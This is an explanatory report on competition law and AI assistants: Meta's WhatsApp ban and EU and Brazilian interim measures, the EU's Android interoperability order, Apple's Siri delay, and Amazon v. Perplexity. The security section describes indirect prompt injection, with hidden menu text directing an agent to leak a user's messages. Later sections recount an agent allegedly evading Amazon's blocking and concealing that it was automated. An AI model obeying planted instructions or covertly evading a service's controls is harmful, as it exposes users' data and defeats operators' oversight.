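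On 15 October 2025, Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to ban general-purpose AI assistants. The ban applied to newcomers immediately and to existing assistants from 15 January 2026. Businesses could still use AI to answer their own customers, and Meta AI remained on WhatsApp. Meta said the chatbots were sending too many messages and needed a different kind of support. Observers quoted by Wolters Kluwer suspected that Meta wanted to make money from this use of WhatsApp but had no way to charge for it.

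Italy's AGCM acted first. It had been investigating since July 2025 whether Meta was illegally tying Meta AI to WhatsApp, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance*. It added the ban to that case in November and imposed interim measures, temporary orders that apply during an investigation, in December. WhatsApp has 37 million users in Italy, according to PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout*. The AGCM was also concerned that only Meta would be able to train its assistant on people's conversations with it in WhatsApp. Meta reopened access in Italy in early 2026.

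The Commission opened its own case in December 2025, covering the rest of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Foo reports in *Meta ordered by EU to allow rival AI chatbots back on WhatsApp* that Poke's developer had complained, as had the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish company. In February the Commission warned Meta that it too might impose interim measures.

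On 4 March 2026 Meta announced that it would readmit rival assistants for a fee. In *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*, the European Commission took the provisional view that the fee had the same effect as the ban. It also extended its case to Italy.

On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, including free access, within five working days. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover. The Commission had issued an interim order like this only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. To issue the order against Meta, the Commission had to show only an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition,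 so it hasn't yet proved that Meta broke the law.

### Why the order follows *Android Auto*

*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (European Commission, 2026) describes the infringement as refusing access to infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties". The words "developed for" match the condition in *Android Auto* that removes the need to prove indispensability. The AGCM's earlier decision repeats the Court's language almost word for word.

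The case against Meta is also stronger because access was "previously open". According to the law firm Steptoe, an abuse is generally easier to show when a company withdraws access than when it refuses access from the start. Steptoe still expects the final decision to depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to rival assistants or just an attractive way to reach users. But after *Android Auto*, indispensability is unlikely to decide the case unless Meta can show that the relaxed test doesn't apply. Meta could argue that it developed the interface for businesses to talk to their customers, not to distribute other companies' assistants. But Android Auto was open only to media and messaging apps, and the Court still treated it as a platform for third parties.

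Lawyers also disagree about why the Commission didn't use the Digital Markets Act, which already covers WhatsApp. Steptoe finds that none of the Act's duties fits, since the duty to open WhatsApp to other services protects rival messaging apps. Wolters Kluwer argues that the ban did fall under another duty, which forbids a gatekeeper from restricting users' ability to switch between services they reach through its platform.

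### Meta's appeal and the rivals' return

Meta objected that the Commission was letting "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European companies that pay for it (Chan 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The order does help OpenAI as much as a start-up, even though OpenAI can afford a fee. But Meta had set these terms itself, carrying the assistants' replies without charge until regulators and rivals challenged its ban. Its objection is a better argument for changing the price than for keeping rivals out.

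Two days after the order, the developer of Poke, a rival to Meta's assistant, announced that Poke would return to WhatsApp in Europe. ChatGPT followed on 13 July, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe after EU forces Meta to open*, but only in the European Economic Area.

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May. Steptoe cites a discouraging precedent for the Commission, which imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health in 2001. The court suspended them within months because it seriously doubted the legal reasoning and didn't consider the harm irreparable. Those measures required IMS to license a copyrighted data format it had refused to share, whereas Meta has to restore access it recently offered.

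The Commission's case may be weakest on irreparable harm. ChatGPT became the most used assistant without depending on WhatsApp, and the ban lasted only a few months. The Commission can answer that small developers might run out of money before the investigation ends, but it would have to show that enough of them depend on WhatsApp for their failure to damage competition.

The Commission published the full decision on 20 October. It rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them and that the fee had restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

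Brazil reached much the same result. Its competition authority, CADE, suspended the ban in January after complaints from the developers of Luzia and another assistant, Zapia. Meta won a federal court order lifting the suspension, as MLex's *Meta wins ruling to lift CADE's block on WhatsApp's AI chatbot terms* reports, but CADE's tribunal unanimously upheld the suspension on 4 March. Meta then announced a fee in Brazil as well. In April the tribunal ruled that the fee violated its order and that Meta should pay a fine of 250,000 reais a day until it complied.

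### An access order needs a price

If a regulator orders access but lets the platform's owner set the price, the owner can charge more than any rival will pay. In Brazil, Meta planned to charge $0.0625 for each ordinary message an assistant sent, the same rate as for marketing messages, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defense upheld preliminary injunction suspending Meta's update*. At that rate, a user who received ten replies a day would cost the assistant's developer $18.75 a month, nearly as much as a $20 subscription brings in, and most people use assistants for free.

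CADE's rapporteur linked this to constructive refusal to deal, in which a company technically offers access but on terms that keep rivals out. Meta called the fee commercially reasonable and comparable to what other platforms charge. One way to test that claim is to ask whether Meta AI could afford the same fee, and at $18.75 a month for a regular user, it almost certainly couldn't.

That doesn't tell a regulator what the fee should be. Suppose each user of an assistant on WhatsApp brings in €3 a month and costs €2 in computing, whichever company runs the assistant, and carrying the messages costs Meta 10 cents. Meta AI then makes a profit of 90 cents on each user. Three possible fees have quite different effects:

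| Monthly fee per user | What Meta gets | What an equally efficient rival keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Loses 10 cents | €1 |
| 10 cents | Covers its cost | 90 cents |
| €1 | Covers its cost and replaces its lost profit on Meta AI | Nothing |

Some economists favour the €1 fee because only a more efficient rival can afford it. But it also protects whatever profit Meta earns from its dominance. *Android Auto* doesn't settle what the fee should be, since the Court told authorities to consider the needs of the company requesting access, the actual cost, and the owner's right to an appropriate benefit. Any fee from just over 10 cents to somewhere below €1 could arguably meet that standard. The regulator would also have to work out the actual cost, mostly from Meta's own records.

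How a platform charges for access also matters. Poke's developer said it would accept "reasonable" charges, preferably per user rather than per message (Ferrari and Crofts, 2026, *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action against Meta*). A fee of €1 per user per month is the same whether the user receives 20 replies or 500. At one cent per message, the fee would be 20 cents for the first user and €5 for the second. A fee per message better reflects the load on WhatsApp, but it penalises the assistants that people use most.

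The Commission avoided these calculations by restoring the old price of zero. A zero price makes sense in a temporary order, which is meant to preserve the previous situation. It would be harder to defend permanently, because *Android Auto* allows a platform's owner to charge and Meta's cost rises with every message.

A regulator may also have to set terms other than price. Meta AI appears in several places inside WhatsApp, while users reach ChatGPT by messaging a phone number. A permanent order might have to specify how prominently WhatsApp must show rival assistants, whether they can use new features and how many messages they may send. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court warned that courts are badly placed to supervise such details, and that forced sharing makes them act as central planners. CADE had to revisit its own order within weeks because the order didn't include a price.

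### Would a messaging app, an AI model or a phone qualify?

The same tests give different results for WhatsApp's business interface, a frontier AI model (one of the most capable available) and a phone operating system. The table shows the likely result for each as of late 2026.

| Question | WhatsApp's business interface | A frontier AI model | A phone operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US: does a monopolist control it?** | Doubtful in the US | No | Arguable |
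| **US: are rivals unable to duplicate it?** | Yes, but they can reach users in other ways | No | Yes, in practice |
| **US: does the owner deny access?** | Yes, under the ban | Sometimes | To some functions |
| **US: could the owner provide access?** | Yes | Yes, if it has the computing power | Yes, with security limits |
| **US: did the owner end a profitable arrangement?** | It ended one, but hardly a profitable one | Possibly | Rarely |
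| **EU: is the owner dominant?** | Yes, provisionally | No | Yes, for Android |
| **EU: did the owner develop it for others?** | Yes | Yes, if it sells access | Yes, but perhaps not every function |
| **EU: if not, is it indispensable?** | Probably not | No | Perhaps, for some functions |
| **EU: can refusal hinder a competing product?** | Yes | Yes, if the owner has its own assistant | Yes |
| **EU: is there a valid excuse?** | The Commission has provisionally found none | Possibly capacity or safety | Possibly security |

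**WhatsApp's business interface** would probably meet the European test for required access but fail the American one. Many Americans use Apple's iMessage or ordinary text messages instead, so it would be hard to prove a monopoly there. Developers can also reach people through app stores and websites, as Meta argued in Europe. Meta did end an existing arrangement, as the ski company did in *Aspen*, but it earned little or nothing from carrying the assistants' replies, so it gave up no obvious profit by banning them. It can also cite the extra load as a business reason. In Europe, free access instead strengthens the case, because it shows that the platform was open.

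A frontier AI model currently fails the essential-facility test under both systems, because the lead among models keeps changing. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the Claude capacity it was selling directly to Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. The cut hurt Windsurf, but Windsurf could offer its customers other companies' models, so Claude wasn't an essential facility for it.

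This could change if one developer moved years ahead and rival assistants couldn't compete without its model. Under EU law, the outcome might then depend on whether the developer had ever sold access to the model. If it had sold other companies access through an API, an authority could argue that the model was developed for third parties and apply *Android Auto*. If the developer had kept the model for its own assistant, the authority would have to prove that the model was indispensable by showing that even a company of similar size couldn't viably build an equivalent. That is difficult to show as long as other large companies are still trying.

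An order to share a model would also be harder to carry out than the WhatsApp order. Every additional request uses scarce computing power, so the developer might have to serve its own customers more slowly. The regulator would have to set a price that covered that computing power and perhaps part of the cost of training. The developer could also refuse some customers on safety grounds, and a competition authority would have trouble judging whether those grounds were genuine. Handing over the trained parameters would avoid the capacity problem, but the developer could no longer control what others did with them.

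A phone operating system is the strongest candidate for required access under the traditional American test, but *Trinko* is still an obstacle. Very few companies could build a rival system and persuade enough people and app developers to adopt it. Microsoft tried for years and gave up. But assistant developers can already offer an ordinary app on an iPhone or Android phone. They lack access to deeper functions, such as starting by voice or reading what is on the screen. If Apple or Google never offered outsiders those functions, there is no earlier arrangement for a court to restore. An American court could still order access as a remedy for some other violation, as in the settlement that required Microsoft to disclose technical information about Windows.

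The European Commission has already found Google dominant in phone operating systems, and Google developed Android for other companies' apps. An authority could therefore rely on *Android Auto* if it treated the whole operating system as the platform. Google could reply that the relevant facility is a particular function it built only for Gemini. Clifford Chance thinks a stricter test, from the EU's Microsoft case, still governs interfaces that the owner never meant to share. Google would also have a better security argument than Meta, because an assistant that can read the whole screen has access to far more information than one that answers messages in a chat. The Commission didn't have to resolve these questions for Android, because it ordered Google under the Digital Markets Act to give rival assistants equal access to features on 16 July 2026, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping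 point*.

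## Can regulators make phone operating systems work equally well with every assistant?

Android users in Europe can wake Google's Gemini by voice while the screen is off and have it order dinner through another company's app. They can install ChatGPT or Claude, but can't use either one in these ways. In July 2026 the European Commission used the Digital Markets Act (DMA) to order Google to make both features available to competing assistants.

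### What Google has to open

Article 6(7) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper to let other companies' products use, free of charge, the same operating system features that its own products use. The gatekeeper may restrict this access only with measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate to protect the integrity of its system. Lawyers call this kind of access vertical interoperability because it connects a platform to the products that run on it. Horizontal interoperability connects competing products, for example when a WhatsApp user messages someone on another app.

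Companies can argue for years about what equal access to a microphone means, so the DMA lets the Commission issue a specification decision, which spells out how a gatekeeper must carry out a duty. The Commission opened proceedings on Android in January 2026 and adopted its decision on 16 July. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the decision is binding but carries no fine, because the Commission did not assess whether Google has broken the law. The Commission would have to open another case to punish Google for ignoring the decision.

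About 60% of EU users have an Android device. The order also covers Android phones from other manufacturers, and Google can't pass the work on to those companies. Google has to document the features, let developers test them, and give rivals any new function of a covered feature as soon as its own services get it. It can't require users to make a rival their default assistant before giving that rival access.

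Manufacturers may still preinstall an assistant, make it the default and charge for that position. In July, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) confirmed in the Android tying case that judges could find a bias towards preinstalled apps. The order therefore lets a rival assistant do more once someone has installed it, but does little to get it installed.

### Ordering dinner with a rival assistant

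Suppose a user who is chopping onions says, "Order my usual from the Thai place." The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* divides the 11 features Google must open into four groups, and an assistant would need features from all four to place this order.

**Invocation** is how the user starts the assistant. One feature lets the phone listen for a wake word at any time, even on standby. The other opens the assistant over the current screen when the user holds down the home button. If a rival assistant lacks these features, the user needs free hands to unlock the phone and find the app, and will probably ask Gemini instead.

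With **context**, the assistant can work out what "my usual" means without asking which Thai place and which dish. Centralised access to app data lets it search what many apps have stored on the phone, such as old receipts, instead of connecting to each app separately. Context-aware intelligence lets it use the screen and the phone's location to make unprompted suggestions, such as a restaurant while the user is chatting with a friend. Ambient data is a live feed from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers, so the assistant could discuss a menu the user is looking at.

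**Actions** let the assistant order the food, when it could otherwise only recommend a restaurant. With structured integration, the delivery app offers the assistant set functions, such as "reorder", and Google has to offer some functions of its own apps, including Gmail and Maps. If the delivery app offers nothing suitable, screen automation lets the assistant open it in a separate virtual window and imitate the user's taps, much as ByteDance's Doubao did in China. System integration lets the assistant change the phone's settings, for example to turn off "do not disturb" before the courier calls.

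Without enough **resources**, the assistant may stop halfway through the order. Background execution lets it finish after the user has locked the phone. The other two features concern AI models that run on the phone itself, which can work offline and keep data off outside servers. A rival may use the models already on the phone, including Google's Gemini Nano, or install its own on the same terms as Google's.

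Small disadvantages also add up across the four stages. If Gemini succeeds at each stage 99% of the time, it completes about 96% of orders. A rival that succeeds at each stage 95% of the time completes only 81%, so it fails almost five times as often. The Commission therefore has to give rivals reliable access to all four groups.

The April 2026 draft listed 13 features. Two of them, proactive suggestions and integration with Google's own services, are no longer separate items, but much of their content remains under context-aware intelligence and structured integration.

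### Gemini keeps its lead until 2027

Google must open the features in the next major version of Android, and by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time. The draft set deadlines in early 2027.

For more than a year after the decision, Gemini may remain the only assistant that can handle the whole dinner order on most Android phones, and some users will get used to ordering through it. The later deadline also affects support for several wake words, the feature that would do most to help people use more than one assistant. It would let someone ask Claude about work and ChatGPT about dinner without touching the phone. A user limited to one wake word has a reason to give everything to the same assistant.

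### Google will help certify its rivals

The Commission lets Google restrict five of the features to assistants that meet certain privacy, security and integrity standards. The five features are centralised access to app data, context-aware intelligence, structured integration, screen automation and system integration. They include everything an assistant needs to act in other apps and most of what it needs to understand the user.

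A developer will apply either to Google or to an independent certifier. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when applications open. Each assessment can take at most four weeks, so a developer that applies on the first day should have an answer about two months before the August deadline. Google can't add commercial conditions, such as a share of the developer's revenue.

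Google still has a lot of influence over which assistants are certified. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) explains that Google approves the independent certifiers, can revoke any certification and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google also sets the details of broad conditions, such as whether an assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Another condition requires advanced reasoning, which has more to do with ability than safety. An assistant that only orders food might fail it and have to use the separate process for other services.

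Google may also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if Google has a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that could immediately harm users. Wolters Kluwer objects that the Commission doesn't define how strong this evidence must be, and that Google's existing tools for disabling apps have sometimes flagged harmless ones.

A short suspension could do lasting damage to an assistant. Suppose Google suspends one for three weeks and then loses the appeal. The assistant can still respond to its wake word, but it can't order dinner, so its users turn to Gemini. Some won't come back, just as many people in the search experiment by Allcott and colleagues stayed with Bing after being paid to use it briefly.

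Google also has a reason to be too strict, even if it acts in good faith. People will blame Android if Google certifies a dangerous assistant, whereas rejecting a safe one leaves Gemini with one fewer competitor. An independent certifier doesn't gain from rejecting a safe assistant, but it depends on Google's approval.

### Did the Commission contradict its Apple decision?

The Commission was stricter with Apple in March 2025, in a specification decision about how iPhones work with other companies' connected devices, such as headphones and watches. It held that a gatekeeper can't choose which companies benefit from Article 6(7) or exclude companies merely because it doesn't trust them. Nobody else can verify such a judgement, so the gatekeeper could use it as an excuse to shut them out.

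Wolters Kluwer argues that the Android certification scheme blatantly contradicts that reasoning, because many of the conditions are really about trust. It thinks the most likely explanation is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than connected devices. That distinction seems reasonable, since headphones can't read a bank message and then open the banking app. But it justifies having a certification scheme more than it justifies giving Google so much control over one. The Commission could have kept the same security tests and chosen the certifiers and the appeal body itself.

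Compliance with the final decision is also harder to check than it would have been under the draft. In several places, the draft required Google to open a particular programming interface, or API. Outside developers can test a documented API and report any faults. The final version often describes the result instead, such as being able to store a model that recognises a wake word. If Google can achieve that result in some other way, the Commission may have to compare how Gemini and its rivals behave on real phones.

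Google also no longer has to publish as much about its progress. The draft required a public version of every progress report, including monthly ones. Now Google has to supply one only for the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for others. Wolters Kluwer applies a distinction that the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz drew in 1984 between "police patrol" oversight, in which regulators look for violations themselves, and "fire alarm" oversight, in which they rely on others to report them. With fewer public reports, outsiders are less able to spot problems and complain, so the Commission has to do more of the monitoring itself.

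One advantage of flexible wording is that Google couldn't satisfy the order by opening a named API and then moving Gemini to a better one. Developers can still complain if Google rejects them or misses the four-week limit, but they will find it harder to prove that something inside Android makes their assistant respond half a second late. According to Wolters Kluwer's *All for one and one for none*, the Commission set explicit speed and delay targets for one iPhone Wi-Fi feature, while its draft for Android wake words had no comparable targets.

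### What deep access exposes

An assistant that can order dinner can also read private messages, see where its user is and tap buttons in her banking app. *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026), written by security managers at Google, argues for caution. Its main concern is indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, a restaurant could put invisible text on its menu page telling the agent to send the customer's recent messages to a stranger. The agent could do this only if it had access to her messages.

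They also identify apparent gaps in the Commission's scheme. An app needs certification to search data that other apps have stored, but not to receive a live feed from the microphone, camera and screen, because ambient data isn't one of the five restricted features. This difference is hard to justify, since much of the stored data eventually appears on the screen. The Commission requires rivals to meet the same conditions for user consent and awareness as Google, so their access needn't be as hidden as Kleidermacher and Liderman suggest. But a user may agree without understanding what a continuous feed will capture.

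Google's managers also object to the requirement that users be able to bypass certification and give any app a power such as screen automation. A fraudster posing as a bank employee could talk a victim through the steps over the phone. But without a bypass, Google and the certifiers would decide which assistants people could fully use on their own phones. A one-day delay before a bypass took effect would make such calls less effective, though the Commission might consider the delay an unnecessary obstacle.

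Some of Google's evidence is weaker than its argument. Its figures for the cost of scams cover fraud in general and don't show how much of that fraud results from giving assistants deeper access. Of the 12 outside experts who signed Google's post, several work for companies that sell security testing or certification. Google also complains that it wouldn't oversee independent certifiers, which is hard to reconcile with its power to approve them and revoke their certifications.

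Apple has an interest in the argument too, because the Commission could make similar demands about the iPhone. Apple (2026) argued in response to the April draft that people can't meaningfully manage permissions for several assistants that constantly read and act across their apps. It added that encryption doesn't protect data from software that has access to it in decrypted form. Apple also complained that Google would have no way to exclude bad actors. The Commission has since added certification and suspension, which address much of that last objection.

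Apple proposed building an agent into the operating system to carry out rival assistants' requests, instead of giving those assistants direct access. If ChatGPT sent a request for the user's usual Thai dinner, Apple's agent would find the dish, place the order and report back. ChatGPT would not need to see the user's messages. This would probably be safer, but even if the phone's owner chose ChatGPT, Apple would decide which requests it could make and how well the job got done. Tencent has a similar arrangement for WeChat, in which outside assistants pass requests to WeChat's own agent.

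Commission officials have dismissed the security argument. Rita Wezembeek, a director in the Commission's digital department, called it a "non-argument" because the DMA already lets companies protect their systems and users (Crofts, 2026, *Google, Apple need to preserve AI assistant choice, senior EU official says*). But in its 2025 Apple decision, the Commission held that only the integrity of the system can justify restrictions, and that legislators had rejected cybersecurity and data protection as separate grounds. The Commission now relies on certification, user consent and general EU law, including the GDPR's privacy rules and the Cyber Resilience Act's security rules.

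### Which risks come from outsiders?

Many of these dangers exist even if Gemini is the only assistant on the phone. The table separates them from the dangers that opening Android adds.

| What could go wrong | With Gemini alone | What opening Android adds |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text on a menu takes over the assistant | Possible | Another target for each assistant with access |
| The assistant misunderstands and orders for ten people | Possible | More or fewer errors, depending on the rival |
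| The developer's servers leak private data | Possible | Another company may hold a copy |
| Criminals disguise spyware as an assistant | Gets no deep access | A new route, which certification is meant to block |
| A caller talks the user into bypassing certification | Nothing to bypass | A new route |
| Several assistants listen at once and drain the battery | Not a problem | A new cost, from 2028 at the latest |

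Suppose every assistant has a 2% chance per year of a serious leak. A user who replaces Gemini with an equally safe rival still faces a 2% risk. If she gives both access to her data, the risk rises to about 4%. Opening Android to equally safe assistants therefore increases the risk only for users who connect more than one.

Restrictions on third parties can reduce the dangers in the lower half of the table, but those in the upper half call for rules that also apply to Gemini. The Commission describes the certification conditions as limits on third parties, so Gemini apparently doesn't have to meet them. If Google had to publish Gemini's results on the same security tests, developers could see whether it was holding them to a stricter standard.

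Google argues that Android already strikes a safe balance. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity run there with limited access, and phone makers can give deeper access to developers they have vetted. But a small developer would need a deal with each manufacturer, and a manufacturer's vetting doesn't guarantee safety. ZTE had approved the Doubao assistant for its phone, but a user's bank balance still appeared on other devices.

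### Why Apple withheld Siri

Apple's response to the DMA shows that a company can also provide equal treatment by withholding a new feature from everyone. In June 2026, Apple announced that the new Siri wouldn't come to iPhones and iPads in the EU, though it still planned to release the assistant there on Macs and its Vision Pro headset (*Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*, 2026). The Commission has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the DMA, but not those of the Mac and Vision Pro.

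Apple and the Commission disagree about what happened in their talks. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Apple had offered a "Trusted System Agent" and an 18-month plan for introducing it. Apple accused the Commission of demanding that any assistant get direct access to users' data without essential protections. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other assistant would have had an equal chance on the iPhone. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) reports that he also said nothing in the DMA stopped Apple from launching new products in the EU.

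Both accounts could be true. If Siri had started with full access and rivals had received theirs in stages, Apple could describe that as a careful rollout and the Commission could describe it as an exemption. The DMA allowed Apple to launch Siri, but launching it took more work because Apple also had to prepare equal access for its competitors.

Google got a similar amount of time in practice. From the date of the decision, it has more than 12 months to open most features and more than 24 to support several wake words, and Gemini keeps working in the meantime. Article 6(7) has formally bound Google since March 2024, but Gemini was already on people's phones when the Commission specified what it required, whereas Apple was asking to launch something new. If that difference determines who gets a transition period, companies have a reason to launch first and negotiate afterwards.

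Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, held a video call on 30 June, but it failed to end the block, according to *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026). Apple released its new operating systems on 14 September, and by the end of that month its *Archive* of announcements showed no European launch of the iPhone version of Siri. European iPhone owners are worse off in the meantime, and they gain from the Commission's firmness only if Apple eventually opens the iPhone. But if Siri had launched alone, many of them might have settled on it before rivals could compete.

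### Google goes to court

Google challenged both July decisions before the EU's General Court on 29 September 2026 (Sood, 2026, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*). Its competition director, Oliver Bethell, said the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android" and expose people's searches (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google appeals against EU order to share data*). Google also argues that Android is already open to other services.

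Google also asked the court for interim measures, but in its statement in The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026), it mentioned only the search-data order. Google doesn't have to open the Android features until August 2027, so the omission doesn't mean that its security concerns about Android are insincere. Challenging a decision in an EU court doesn't automatically suspend it, so Google has to keep preparing. The case was still pending at the end of September 2026, and a ruling may not come before the deadline.

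### How to tell whether it worked

The order is meant to give assistants equal access, so the Commission should first test whether they have it. Gemini's market share would be a poor measure of the order's success, because people might try several equally capable assistants and still prefer Gemini, or ChatGPT might grow for reasons unrelated to Android.

The Commission could have Gemini and its rivals place the same dinner orders on the same phones, and record how many each completes, how long they take and how much battery they use. Reliably distinguishing a 90% success rate from an 85% one would take roughly 700 orders with each assistant. But a rival might do worse because its model is worse. A better test would compare Gemini's normal version with a copy installed as an outside app. Both would use the same model, so any difference would come from the access Android provides. This test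 would require Google's cooperation, which the Commission could request as part of its monitoring over the next two years.

Certification records would show whether smaller companies benefit. If OpenAI and Anthropic pass within four weeks while most start-ups fail on vaguely worded conditions, Google has opened Android to its largest rivals and few others. The Commission should also look at how many suspensions Google loses on appeal and how long those suspensions lasted. Security incidents should be counted separately for Gemini, certified rivals and apps that users let in through the bypass. A problem confined to the bypass would justify changing the bypass, but not shutting out certified assistants.

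Researchers could test whether equal access changes which assistants people use by comparing Android users in the EU with those in a country where Google hasn't opened the same features, before and after August 2027. If rival assistants gain more users in the EU, mostly among people who use the newly opened features, the order is probably the reason, but it probably isn't if they gain users at the same rate in both places.

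## Can a user's agent act on services that want to keep it out?

The Android order requires Google to let rival assistants tap through other companies' apps, but it doesn't require those companies to allow this. A shop or delivery app can still try to block an agent, as 151 Chinese apps did with the Doubao phone. In the United States, Amazon has blocked several developers' agents from its shop and sued one of the developers.

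### Connecting to a service or using its screens

Suppose a user asks her agent to reorder coffee filters. If the shop offers agents a structured connection, the agent sends a short message with the product number, quantity and address, and gets back a price and an order number. The shop decides which functions to offer, which agents may use them and how many requests each may send.

The agent can also open the shop's website and use it as the user would, much as Doubao did with Chinese shopping apps. This is slower, because the model has to interpret every new page from a screenshot or the page's code. But the shop doesn't have to approve anything, since it already sends its pages to anyone with a browser.

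An agent therefore doesn't need the shop's permission to work, but it may still need permission legally, because the shop's terms can forbid automated use and computer-misuse laws punish unauthorised access.

### Can closed platforms stay closed?

Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that agents will make interoperability cheap and almost impossible to prevent. Large platforms gain from staying incompatible with their rivals. Connecting two services has also been expensive, because engineers had to match one service's data fields to the other's, write the connecting code and repair it after every change.

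A language model can do much of the work of connecting two services. It can infer that "postcode" in one system means "ZIP" in another, write code to convert between them, and reuse that code for later requests. If a service offers no connection at all, the agent can use the same screens a person would. Marro and Torr conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent can replicate anything a person can do on a computer, so a platform gains little by closing its connections.

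Agents have become much better at using websites. On WebArena, a test in which agents carry out tasks on websites, the best score rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, while people score 78.24%. But the test's websites are copies that don't try to keep agents out, so the scores don't show whether Amazon can detect an agent and block it.

Services have several ways to keep agents out. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, by Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), describes an arms race over detection. Websites used to rely on robots.txt, a file with instructions for automated visitors, and on signs of automation such as impossibly fast clicking. Amazon now uses its robots.txt file to tell two of OpenAI's crawlers to stay away, but a crawler can ignore the file, as EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points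 out. Newer agents work inside a browser where the user has already signed in, and can imitate human mouse movements. Websites respond with tougher tests, and developers find ways around those too.

A service can also punish the user. The head of product at the social network X threatened to ban anyone who experimented with this kind of automated access. That threat deters users even if X catches only some agents. If an agent saves someone an hour a month but has a 5% chance of getting her banned from an account she has had for ten years, she may well decide not to use it.

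The terms of service provide the legal basis for such bans. A company can close the account of a customer who breaks them, and may be able to sue a developer that accepted the terms itself or persuaded customers to break them. Suing individual shoppers would make little commercial sense. In litigation between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, courts held that collecting public pages without logging in probably wasn't hacking, but that LinkedIn could enforce its terms, which banned automated collection.

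American companies can sometimes sue for trespass as well. In 2000 a court barred an auction-comparison company from searching eBay with software that generated about 1.5% of the site's daily traffic. California's Supreme Court later rejected a similar claim by Intel over mass emails, because the emails hadn't damaged or impaired Intel's computers. An agent that buys coffee filters for one customer adds very little load, so a shop would have to show harm from many agents together.

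The most serious threat to developers came from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which carries criminal penalties. Power Ventures let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page, much as Marro and Torr hope agents will do. Facebook told the company to stop, but it continued with its users' permission, and in 2016 a federal appeals court held it liable under the Act. If the same reasoning applied to agents, a user's consent wouldn't protect the developer once a platform had objected.

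### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Amazon tested that idea in a lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI start-up. About a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), Perplexity had agreed to stop using its agents on Amazon, but it started again when it released its browser, Comet.

Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer and works like any other browser, except that it includes an optional agent called the Assistant. If a user asks for coffee filters, the Assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use this line to show when an agent was active, so Amazon couldn't easily tell the Assistant from a customer.

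Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. Amazon alleges in its complaint that Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded the barrier within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the identifying text for this purpose. In a letter on 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of endangering customers' data and degrading their shopping, for example by not offering to add a product to a delivery already on its way. Perplexity called the legal threats bullying. Amazon sued on 4 November under the federal Act and California's equivalent. It argued that trespassing with code instead of a lockpick was still unlawful, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

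On 9 March 2026 a district judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a ban that applies while a case continues. The judge, who had called the decision close at the hearing, found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the customer's permission but not Amazon's. Perplexity appealed the next day, and the appeals court suspended the ban while it considered the case.

A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the injunction on 4 August. The decision in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), written by Judge Milan Smith, depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The Act punishes a person who gains entry to a computer without authorisation. The panel held that the Assistant is a tool and not a person, so either the user or Perplexity must have gained entry. It concluded that the user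 did, because the user's browser requests pages from Amazon, while Perplexity's servers only receive screenshots and return instructions. The California claim failed for the same reason.

Amazon had relied on the Power Ventures case, but the panel noted that the earlier court had simply assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers. The panel also applied the rule that courts read ambiguous criminal laws narrowly. Under Amazon's reading of the law, a customer who asked Comet to buy coffee filters might be guilty of helping to commit a federal crime.

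The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm unconvincing. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the panel considered this harm too abstract. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's.

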